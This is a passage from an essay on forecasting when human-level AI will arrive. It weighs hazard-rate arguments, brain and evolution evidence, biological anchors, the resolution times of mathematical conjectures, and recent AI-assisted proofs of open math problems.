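That assumes people can look for the idea on weaker machines. If they could only start once the hardware was cheap, the median would be 35 years. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) describe an argument with this second structure in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, and attribute versions of it to several writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to this argument, computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within several decades, and the software will probably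 follow within two decades of that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

This is "Moore's law hence AI" with some time allowed for developing the software. If "probably" means a 70% chance, the median time from the arrival of cheap hardware to working software is under 12 years. Sandberg found that better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and a few other areas, but that better software had often brought larger improvements. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in intelligence.

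If ideas are the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving while people look for them. Salamon (2011) pointed out that by the time someone designs the software, there may be enough computing power to run it at far more than human speed. If the price of computing halves every two years and the idea arrives ten years after the hardware is good enough, 32 copies can run for the original price of one. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would lead to fairly gradual change, because the first system would use nearly all the computing power its builders could afford. A late arrival could bring very sudden change. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition, though a slow final stretch of engineering would make the change more gradual.

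### Could the odds drop sharply after 2030?

All the hazard rates so far stay level or change gradually. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, another AI researcher, debated whether the rate could be high until about 2030 and then fall steeply. They were discussing AI that can do almost anything better than people, which is more advanced than human-level AI. Demski put the chance of such AI by about 2030 at 50% to 60% when the debate began and at about 30% when it ended.

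Demski expected a steep fall for two reasons. Companies had been increasing the computing power of their largest training systems about 3.55-fold a year, and he thought they couldn't sustain this beyond 2030, and perhaps not beyond 2028, without something extreme happening. He would also take a lack of dramatic results by then as evidence against deep learning, the approach behind current systems.

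Benson-Tilsen said he could understand someone who thought of each year as drawing a ball from an urn with a 10% chance of success. That is a constant hazard rate, which gives a 41% chance of success over five years and, if those years fail, still a 10% chance in the sixth. He could also accept a high rate that declined slowly, but he couldn't see why it should drop sharply. AI might need slightly or much more tinkering than Demski expected, and new resources often take longer than planned to reach the right projects. An insight can take years to put into practice and lead to other insights along the way. Each of these possibilities moves some of the probability past 2030 and smooths the curve.

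The mixture of easy and hard cases can show how much of the fall in the hazard rate comes from the evidence alone. Even odds on medians of 5 and 50 years imply a 28% chance of success within five years, close to Demski's final figure. After five years of failure, the hazard rate falls only from 7.2% to 5.4%. A sharp drop from the evidence alone requires much stronger beliefs. For example, if someone thinks current methods have a 60% chance of working, and is 95% sure that if they do work they will succeed within five years, then five years of failure would cut that person's hazard rate from about 28% to under 5%. Benson-Tilsen allowed that there could be a specific method that ought to work soon and whose failure would count against everything like it, but he said he had never heard anyone make a convincing case for one.

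Demski replied that the cliff came mainly from the money running out. Benson-Tilsen's essay quotes Shulman's underlying argument that nobody knows how much computing power AI will take, so every tenfold increase has some chance of being enough, and the yearly chance is high while companies are moving through those increases quickly. When computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes less than two years. If it only doubled every two years, a tenfold increase would take nearly seven, and the hazard rate would fall to a little over a quarter of its former level. Applying this reduction to only the easy case in the mixture cuts the overall rate after five failed years from 5.4% to 2.2%.

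Demski's steep fall is therefore justified if growth in computing stops abruptly and human-level AI depends on more computing. If the slowdown is spread over 2028 to 2032, the fall will be too. The second condition is more doubtful. Demski said that if nothing changed by mid-2030 except the size of training runs, he would put the chance at no more than 10%. At least two-thirds of his 30% therefore depended on something else, mostly better training methods. Tighter budgets would slow the search for those methods too, but probably less abruptly than they would slow the growth of training runs.

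This affects the median as well as the years around 2030. Two people who agreed in mid-2025 on a 30% chance within five years could still have very different medians. If the hazard rate stays at the implied 6.9% a year, the median is 2035. If it drops to 2% in 2030, the median is about 2047. The difference matters in practice to Benson-Tilsen because he thinks people working on AI risk put too little effort into projects that would take decades to produce results.

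Demski and Benson-Tilsen disagreed even more about how fast the necessary ideas will come. Demski counted two major changes in how companies trained language models: the use of human feedback in ChatGPT in November 2022, and training on problems with checkable answers in September 2024. He took this as a rate of about one every two years, and thought one or two more might be enough to produce AI systems that could make major innovations themselves. At that rate, the chance of at least one more within five years is 92%, the chance of at least two is 71%, and the chance of at least four is 24%. Two past cases are very little to base a rate on, but if changes of this size are all that's missing, Demski's 30% looks cautious.

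Benson-Tilsen thinks AI needs big ideas of a kind that most researchers never have and a lucky one has once. He put the chance that the big companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%. If the chance is the same each year, under 4% in five years implies a median wait of at least 85 years. He agreed that AI tools could speed up the search, but thought they were unlikely to do much more than double its pace. Doubling the pace would raise 4% to about 8%.

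Demski expected a larger effect, because he thinks AI research has been held back mainly by the work of turning ideas into programs that run. A professor's vision might take generations of students 30 years to build, and Demski asked what would happen if AI tools cut that to a few weeks. The speedup depends on how much of the search is this kind of work. If it is half, making it almost instant doubles the pace, matching Benson-Tilsen's limit. If it is 90%, the pace rises tenfold, and a 4% chance over five years becomes 34%, slightly more than Demski's own estimate.

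Neither could measure that share. Benson-Tilsen is pessimistic about the remaining ideas partly because evolution found them through a vast search that tested whole animals over whole lifetimes.

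## What brains and evolution suggest about the algorithm's difficulty

The human brain does everything that human-level AI is supposed to do, so at least one algorithm for it exists. Several researchers have tried to judge from biology how complicated that algorithm is, and therefore how long it might take to find.

### A brain that starts nearly blank

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in detail that the algorithm is fairly simple. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (2026) argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts out sending signals no more helpful than chance and becomes useful only by learning. This part includes the cerebellum and the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles vision, language and planning. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which work from birth, make up most of the rest.

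Byrnes thinks genes supply a newborn's cortex with a learning algorithm, a wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns, so it isn't a blank slate. Similarly, engineers choose a learning rule and a layout for an artificial neural network, fill it with random numbers, and let training adjust those numbers until the network can recognise faces. The trained network is enormously complicated, but nobody designed that complexity, and the learning rule fits on a page. So researchers would need to work out how the brain learns, but not what an adult brain has learned. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes called this "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain as a whole.

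Part of Byrnes's evidence is that the cortex looks much the same throughout. Some regions have three layers of cells and others six, but the change between them is gradual, as he would expect if they all ran variations of one algorithm. If they do, a researcher who fully understood one patch would already understand much of how the others work. It is also hard to see how similar tissue could handle both sight and grammar unless it learned them. Byrnes also points to the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, which seem to connect to nearby inputs at random. Other cells could use such scrambled signals only by learning how.

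Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker think instead that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If they are right, researchers would have to work out many mechanisms rather than one. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the uniform cortex as a popular idea in neuroscience. But Byrnes isn't sure how many neuroscientists would accept his wider hypothesis, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

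Others accept that the cortex is fairly uniform but doubt that it contains an insight AI researchers are missing. The neuroscientist Beren Millidge has written that work on machine learning models has already revealed many of its secrets. Some of Byrnes's readers suspect that the main thing LLMs lack is an equivalent of the structures beneath the cortex. If so, researchers might be able to add parts to an LLM without replacing it.

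In 2025 Byrnes predicted that brain-like AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. He later restated this as probably within 25 years, without overwhelming confidence. He was forecasting superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, but he expects it within about two years of the new approach first looking relevant, so his dates for human-level AI would be almost the same. He supported the low end by pointing out that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. The high end is mostly a judgement that hard problems can stay unsolved for a long time, and he has also said that working out the brain's learning algorithms might take 100 years. His range is narrower than would be justified if researchers were searching for a single idea with the same chance of being found in each year that it was still missing.

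Byrnes argues that at least one important learning algorithm remains undiscovered, because neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works but simulations based on them can do only toy tasks. This is his main answer to the objection that someone would already have found such a profitable algorithm. He concedes that people rarely make sudden breakthroughs that were possible years earlier, though he lists a few, such as wheels on suitcases. He also notes that a $1 million prize hasn't produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof may look elegant once someone has it.

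This is a good reply to anyone who says there is nothing left to find, unless Millidge is right. It gives much weaker support to a forecast of 25 years. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, so a forecaster who gives them even odds of succeeding soon needs a reason to think the next decades will go better.

### What fits in the genome

The plan for a newborn's brain has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to store, so the whole genome is about 750 megabytes. Byrnes gives the figure as under one gigabyte. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Large AI models fill files hundreds of times bigger, so the brain's starting design must be small compared with what a trained system contains.

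The missing algorithm may be large compared with what a person can work out. The human genome's 750 megabytes would fill about 375,000 pages as plain text. If only 1% of the genome described how the brain learns, that would be 3,750 pages.

Byrnes puts more weight on another point than on this argument. He notes, as Sutskever does, that people can learn subjects evolution never prepared them for. Byrnes's examples are quantum mechanics and rocket engineering. He thinks the algorithm must therefore rely on very general regularities, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things, and he doubts that such an algorithm could be very intricate.

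One of Byrnes's readers replied that the genome isn't the whole plan for the brain, because machinery in cells and the womb also helps build it. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too, which seems mostly right. The reader also argued, more convincingly, that evolution may have packed the genome's information tightly, so a megabyte of it could hold many more separate ideas than a megabyte of tidy computer code. The genome also leaves out everything people learn from parents, schools and books, and an AI would need a source for that knowledge.

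The size of the genome doesn't show how long the algorithm would take to find, which is the most important omission for a forecaster. A random 13-character password takes only 13 bytes to write down, but if it contains 100 bits of randomness, someone making a billion guesses a second would need about 20 trillion years, on average, to find it. Researchers don't guess blindly, since they can use partial successes to see that they are getting closer. But the size of the genome doesn't show how many partial successes there are along the way, and without them a short algorithm could take longer to find than a long one.

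Many people think brain-like AI is centuries away because the brain is so complicated. Estimates from neuroscientists are harder to find, and they often concern a different task. Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* quotes one who would be "shocked" if uploading a human mind worked within 100 years, though he thought it might happen in 200. Uploading means emulating a particular person's whole brain, so it has to capture everything that brain has learned. That could take two centuries even if someone discovered the learning algorithm next year. But if Pinker is right about built-in modules, uploading a mind and building brain-like AI are more alike, and the long estimates deserve more weight.

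### Evolution as a search that succeeded

Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight or understanding, which suggests that engineers, who have both, should be able to produce it too. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) breaks this argument into steps. Evolution produced intelligence, so doing so wasn't extremely hard for evolution. Anything that wasn't extremely hard for evolution won't be extremely hard for engineers, so they will probably produce intelligence before long.

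The fact that evolution produced human intelligence may be no evidence of how hard it was to produce. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilisation would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet. It would find the same thing if intelligence evolved on almost every such planet.

Philosophers disagree about this. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should take their own existence as evidence for theories on which many observers exist. Someone who began with even odds on the two possibilities above would consider easy evolution about 10^1000 times more likely than hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this rule also leads to other extreme conclusions. For instance, anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to be certain of it.

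Under the rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every member of that group comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so people's own existence favours neither theory. They can still learn from anything that observers didn't need in order to exist. For example, suppose it is equally likely at first that echolocation exists on all planets with observers and that it exists on only 1% of them. People could have evolved without bats or dolphins, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second.

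### Clever animals and the age of the Earth

Clever animals outside the human line are evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from ours later, also became clever independently. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without any training. Humans could have evolved and asked this question even if none of these animals had become clever, so evolution probably doesn't require extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to an animal as clever as a crow.

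The evidence is weaker at both ends of that path. Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, so the shared ancestor may have had a lucky feature that all its clever descendants inherited. At the other end, no other animal has reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because the last step is hard, or because the first species to take it crowds out the rest. A crow's brain might also work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to conversation.

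Slides by Shulman list three possible explanations for how human-level intelligence evolved. It may evolve fairly easily once there are nervous systems, in which case the algorithm is probably not very hard to find. The hard step may instead be getting from the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a human, which would fit the view of experts who think current AI is one idea short. Or the ancestral brain may, by luck, have had a design that was easy to extend. Researchers would then need to have copied the right features of that design, and they can't tell whether they have.

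Humans evolved late in the period when Earth can support life, which suggests that intelligence is not very easy to evolve. Earth formed about 4.5 billion years ago and will probably become too hot for life in a little over a billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, people should expect to find themselves on a younger planet.

The timing of human evolution also counts against a long series of unlikely steps. Suppose evolution had to complete n steps in order, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable period. The chance of completing them all by time t is then roughly proportional to t^n. Humans appeared about 80% of the way through Earth's habitable period, and among planets where evolution completes all n steps, the share that finish at least this early is 0.8^n. That is 51% for three steps and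 21% for seven, but only 1% for 20. This practically rules out hundreds of unlikely steps, unless Earth would have become uninhabitable much sooner than the Sun's expansion implies.

This limits how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was. Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that a person must pick by trial and error within an hour. Among the few who succeed, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years will have taken about the same time.

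Hard steps should typically be hundreds of millions of years apart, so Shulman and Bostrom are confident that at most one has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lines split about 6 million years ago. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how such a step might happen. An easy part of the mind works with a crude version of a hard part, and selection gradually improves the easy part until the real version of the hard part appears by luck. Brains would seem to have improved steadily, even though the most important idea was almost impossible to find.

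This evidence fits one or two missing ideas better than dozens. It doesn't show how long any of them will take to find, and it covers only the steps that were hard for evolution, which may not be the ones that are hard for people.

### Replacing the idea with a quantity of computation

Engineers could in principle rerun evolution on computers instead of finding the algorithm themselves. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16, and computers had recently been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, closing the gap would take between 100 and 190 years. A well-designed search would be much more efficient than natural evolution, but they couldn't tell whether this would reduce the required computation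 by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built a full forecast around estimates like these. Her biological anchors model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which need not coincide exactly with human-level AI. One anchor starts from the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. At 10^15 operations a second, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10^24 operations. The highest anchor, about 10^41 operations, covers all the computation done by nervous systems over evolution. Cotra weighted these and several anchors in between, added forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and got a median date of around 2050.

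The model represents new ideas only as algorithmic progress, a steady fall in the computation needed. It has no separate term for the time until someone has a crucial insight.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2021 that a model like this cannot predict when a discovery will happen. He argued that the computation an AI needs depends on its algorithm, so measuring the brain, which runs a different algorithm, cannot show how much computation an unknown one would need. He noted that the brain also uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

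Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had relied on Cotra's model more than on anything else for his forecasts. In the *Most Important Century ebook*, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. He replied to Yudkowsky that the model was still useful for setting rough bounds. If known methods would work given enough computation, a new insight can only make AI arrive sooner, so the model's date is roughly the latest that AI would arrive. This reasoning fails if known methods wouldn't work at any affordable scale. The evolution anchor is supposed to cover that case, but it assumes that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. If Earth was extraordinarily lucky that intelligence evolved here, engineers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets.

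Another defence is that cheaper computing helps people find the idea. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human lifetime cost about $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Many more groups could then test new ideas at the scale of a brain, which should raise the chance of finding the right one in any given year. The commenter thought this alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Byrnes expects the right algorithm to need even less computation, about a thousandth of what was used to train GPT-4. If he is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle some time ago, and forecasts of computing power are little help in predicting when the idea will come.

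In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast earlier, to about 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander reassessed her original model in 2026 and found most of its inputs roughly correct. The one large exception was algorithms, which had improved much faster than she assumed. The only study available in 2020 had found that the computation needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months. Cotra relied on this study but assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. Over a decade, a 16-month halving time cuts the computation needed about 180-fold, while a 30-month one cuts it only 16-fold. Alexander thought even the study's figure would have given a date much too late.

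One of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if she'd had a better figure for algorithms. The reader noted that her 2022 revision made about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she had other inputs to adjust. Alexander had considered this explanation but came to believe it less, because she'd had no other study to choose.

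It is too early to judge the 2050 date, but the least accurate input was the one representing new ideas, about which Yudkowsky had said biology could reveal little. However, much of the progress that Cotra underestimated came from many successive improvements to existing methods, which resembles steady work more than the discovery of a missing insight.

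## How long earlier discoveries took

Biology gives little idea of how long people will take to find a missing algorithm, so some forecasters look at how long earlier discoveries took. Mathematics has some of the best records, because the date a conjecture was posed is usually known, as is the date it was settled, if it has been.

### The record of mathematical conjectures

In 2014 AI Impacts, which surveys machine learning researchers, listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia with the dates they were posed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal reports that the waiting times closely fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years.

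AI Impacts used the Kaplan-Meier method, which includes conjectures that are still open as well as those that people have resolved. Averaging only the resolved ones would make the wait look too short, because the problems that have lasted longest are often still open. For each age at which people resolved a conjecture, the method calculates what share of the conjectures open until that age stayed open, then multiplies these shares together. A conjecture that is open today counts up to its present age and then drops out of the calculation.

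For example, suppose mathematicians solved one conjecture after 10 years and another after 50, and two others are still open after 20 and 100 years. Three of the four, or 75%, were still open after year 10. The 20-year-old conjecture is too young to count at year 50. One of the remaining two was solved that year, so the estimated share still open falls to half of 75%, or 37.5%. Averaging only the two solved cases would give 30 years and leave out a problem that has been open for a century.

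A half-life of 117 years means a hazard rate of about 0.6% a year. At that rate, a conjecture has a 6% chance of being solved within ten years and a 16% chance within thirty. The expert in the opening example, who gave even odds of finding the missing idea within 15 years, assumed a hazard rate nearly eight times as high. If human-level AI needed two ideas, one after the other, and each took as long as a typical conjecture, the median wait would be about 280 years.

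These figures apply only to conjectures that people remember, and Bergal lists several resulting biases without working out their directions. People are perhaps more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. In that case the list is missing old conjectures that nobody solved, and the true half-life is longer than 117 years. Very recent solutions are probably easier to remember too. If mathematicians pose more conjectures now than they used to, the recently solved ones will include many that were posed recently, which also makes the estimated half-life too short.

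Choosing famous conjectures biases the estimate in the opposite direction. A conjecture that somebody proves in a week rarely gets a name or a Wikipedia page, so the list probably contains too many hard problems, and ordinary conjectures would have a shorter half-life. But this may not matter much for forecasting AI. If an idea is missing, a large and well-funded field has failed to find it for decades, so it is more like the famous conjectures than ordinary ones.

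Few conjectures are old enough to inform the far end of the curve, so that part could be too high or too low. Bergal also left out of the fit the last point, at 750 years, where the share of conjectures still open falls to zero, which an exponential curve never reaches. The fitted curve gives about 1% at that age, so the omission makes little difference.

A larger worry is that mathematics may not be comparable to AI at all. Bergal applies the figure to AI only to the extent that open theoretical problems there resemble open problems in mathematics. A handful of people may work on a famous conjecture in a given decade, whereas companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. A year therefore doesn't represent the same amount of searching in the two fields.

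### Whether a problem's age matters

On the exponential curve, a conjecture that has been open for 160 years has the same 0.6% chance of being resolved next year as one posed last week. If the list mixes easy and hard problems, the older conjecture has a lower chance than the newer one.

The data can't easily settle this. Suppose half of all conjectures have a half-life of 60 years and the other half 270 years. The median wait is again 117 years, and for the first two centuries the share still open stays within five percentage points of Bergal's curve. After 300 years, 25% of the mixture is still open, compared with 17% on Bergal's curve, but the data include few cases that long. Forgotten failures would also distort the data most at that range, since they are the cases that would reveal the hard group.

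In this mixture, the hazard rate starts at 0.7% and falls to 0.4% for a problem that has lasted 167 years, as the Riemann hypothesis had when a proof appeared in November 2026. For a problem that has lasted 70 years, about as long as AI has been a field, the rate is just under 0.6%, almost the same as on the exponential curve. So a forecaster who uses conjectures as the reference class doesn't need to settle whether a problem's age affects its hazard rate. Age would matter more if the easy and hard groups differed more in difficulty.

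An old problem can also be easier than it looks because people have searched in the wrong direction. In 2026 an AI system disproved an 80-year-old conjecture that most mathematicians had believed. Attempts to prove it were bound to fail, so they showed little about how hard it was to disprove.

### Flight, fission and fusion

Famous inventions seem to support much shorter forecasts. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. Wilbur told this story in a 1908 speech in Paris and added that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. He made the remark to Orville after a discouraging season in which their glider produced much less lift than they had calculated.

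In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each split atom releases particles that split more atoms. Rutherford was right that the methods he knew, which bombarded atoms one at a time, used far more energy than they released, but he failed to allow for methods that nobody had thought of yet.

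Enrico Fermi's doubts in 1939 about a nuclear chain reaction were weaker than people often suggest. Yudkowsky describes Fermi as 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he built the first reactor. The figure comes from Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten percent. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi's estimate wasn't much of a failure. He also began experiments on the question almost immediately.

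Yudkowsky argues that experts who can't see how to do something feel much the same whether it is two years away or fifty, so that feeling is poor evidence of when it will happen. He doesn't claim that an estimate of fifty years usually means two. He adds that discoveries depend on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else has even less warning. While Fermi's team was assembling its reactor in a squash court in Chicago, most physicists outside the project had no way of knowing how close the team was to succeeding.

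People may remember these cases because they were surprising. They rarely quote inventors who correctly predicted that success would take fifty years, or who predicted five and never succeeded. Without a record of all such predictions, the anecdotes can't show how often a distant forecast is followed by a quick success. They do show that it can happen even to the people doing the work, which is a reason not to be certain that human-level AI is decades away.

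Fusion power is the standard counterexample. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel. The lasers had drawn about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the reaction produced. No fusion plant supplies commercial electricity yet.

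Physicists in 1955 knew how fusion powers the Sun, and the remaining work seemed laborious but routine. Controlled fusion has still taken far longer than Bhabha expected. Once someone finds the missing idea for AI, making it work might take about as long as the nine years between Szilard's idea and a working reactor, or it might take much longer, as fusion has.

To get beyond anecdotes, AI Impacts searched for sudden jumps in technology. It found ten that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the 1858 transatlantic telegraph cable and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

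These counts don't give a hazard rate. People suggested many of the cases as likely jumps, so the search was bound to find more jumps than a random sample of technologies would. Some of the ten, such as the steamship Great Eastern and the George Washington Bridge, also came from building on a much larger scale rather than from a new insight. The size of a jump shows how much changed when a technology arrived, but a forecaster of the missing idea needs to know how long people had been looking.

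### The same question put to different classes

The choice of reference class can matter more than anything in the data, which is known as the reference-class problem. It is easy to see when we estimate, for each of several classes, the chance that someone finds the missing idea within ten years if it is like the cases in that class.

For a class with only a few cases, a simple way to estimate the yearly rate of success is to divide the number of successes by the total years of searching, including searches that haven't succeeded yet. The chain reaction took nine years from Szilard's idea. Fusion power hasn't succeeded in the 71 years since Bhabha's forecast. Flight took 104 years if the search began in 1799, when George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aircraft, but only four if it began in 1899, when the Wrights took up the problem.

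| Reference class | Rate | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered conjectures | Half-life of 117 years | 6% | 16% |
| Flight from 1799, chain reaction, fusion | 2 successes in 184 years | 10% | 28% |
| Flight from 1899, chain reaction, fusion | 2 successes in 84 years | 21% | 51% |
| Flight from 1899, chain reaction | 2 successes in 13 years | 79% | 99% |
| Major changes in training language models, as Demski counts them | 1 every 2 years | 99% | Nearly 100% |

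The ten-year estimates range from 6% to 99%. Much of the spread comes from two small choices that involve no facts about AI. Moving the start of the search for flight from Cayley to the Wrights doubles the ten-year figure, and then leaving out fusion nearly quadruples it.

Averaging the five ten-year figures still requires someone to decide which classes to include and how much weight each deserves. The mean is 43%, but it falls to 29% without Demski's class. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy uses several classes to bound the chance of success in the first year of trying, which at least makes the choice visible.

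A good reference class includes failures as well as successes, and the forecaster should be able to say what belongs in it without knowing how each case turned out. The conjectures come closest to this, despite the gaps in what people remember. Flight and fission form a poor class, since they are included only because they succeeded. Demski's class consists of changes that worked, and nobody knows whether the missing idea is of the same size. These flaws are a reason to trust the high figures less, but they don't make conjectures a close match for AI.

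### Open problems that AI systems have solved

Every row of the table except the last describes a search that people carried out without much help from AI. Mathematics is the first field to show what happens to these rates when AI is used in the search.

Many of the early tests used problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of questions when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected more than 1,200 of them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 565 of these were solved and 652 were open in the summer of 2026.

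In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, made the first big claim, that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom explained that "open" on his site means that he personally doesn't know of a solution. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 of the conjectures he listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. So some problems listed as open for a long time were easier than they seemed, because someone had already solved them and the solutions had been forgotten.

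In early January, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof. In May, a second DeepMind team reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

On May 20 OpenAI announced a result that mathematicians took much more seriously. In 1946 Erdős had conjectured how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a top mathematics journal without hesitation.

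OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least ten years. OpenAI put the cost of each result at under $2,000. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. As with the stories about Wright and Fermi, nobody can calculate a success rate from a list that leaves out the failures.

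In October OpenAI reported that it had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts that it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the claimed success rate is about 9%. Most results came from a single fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

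### What others have verified

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, because a sign error in one had undermined two others, and revised 14 more. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his specialty. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

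By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the majority that no computer has checked. If each family has one main result, about 156 of the 4,000 problems, or 4%, have computer-checked solutions.

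Even a Lean proof needs some human checking, because the code may prove something other than what the paper claims. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

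OpenAI's next Millennium claim went through a slower process. In October, the company said a model had proved that Yang-Mills theory, the framework physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound, which is half of one Millennium problem. Five outside physicists checked whether the Lean code addressed the right question, and on November 10 they said they were satisfied that it did. They also said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI has not released (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

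The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the major results and the best checked. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, having developed it with the company's model Claude. A day later, the volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the code compiles and proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept every step.

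The proof also indirectly confirmed one of OpenAI's October claims, that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis implies this, so the claim is true whether or not the argument in OpenAI's manuscript is sound.

Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

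A more recent claim is still unconfirmed. On November 24 OpenAI published a paper on how fast computers can multiply matrices, and two outside researchers noticed that one step in it would settle a question about computer circuits that had been open since the early 1970s. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI hadn't mentioned this result separately, and that it is unclear whether anyone there had seen its importance. If the step is correct, an AI system produced an important idea that its owners may have overlooked, and the same could happen to an idea that human-level AI needs.

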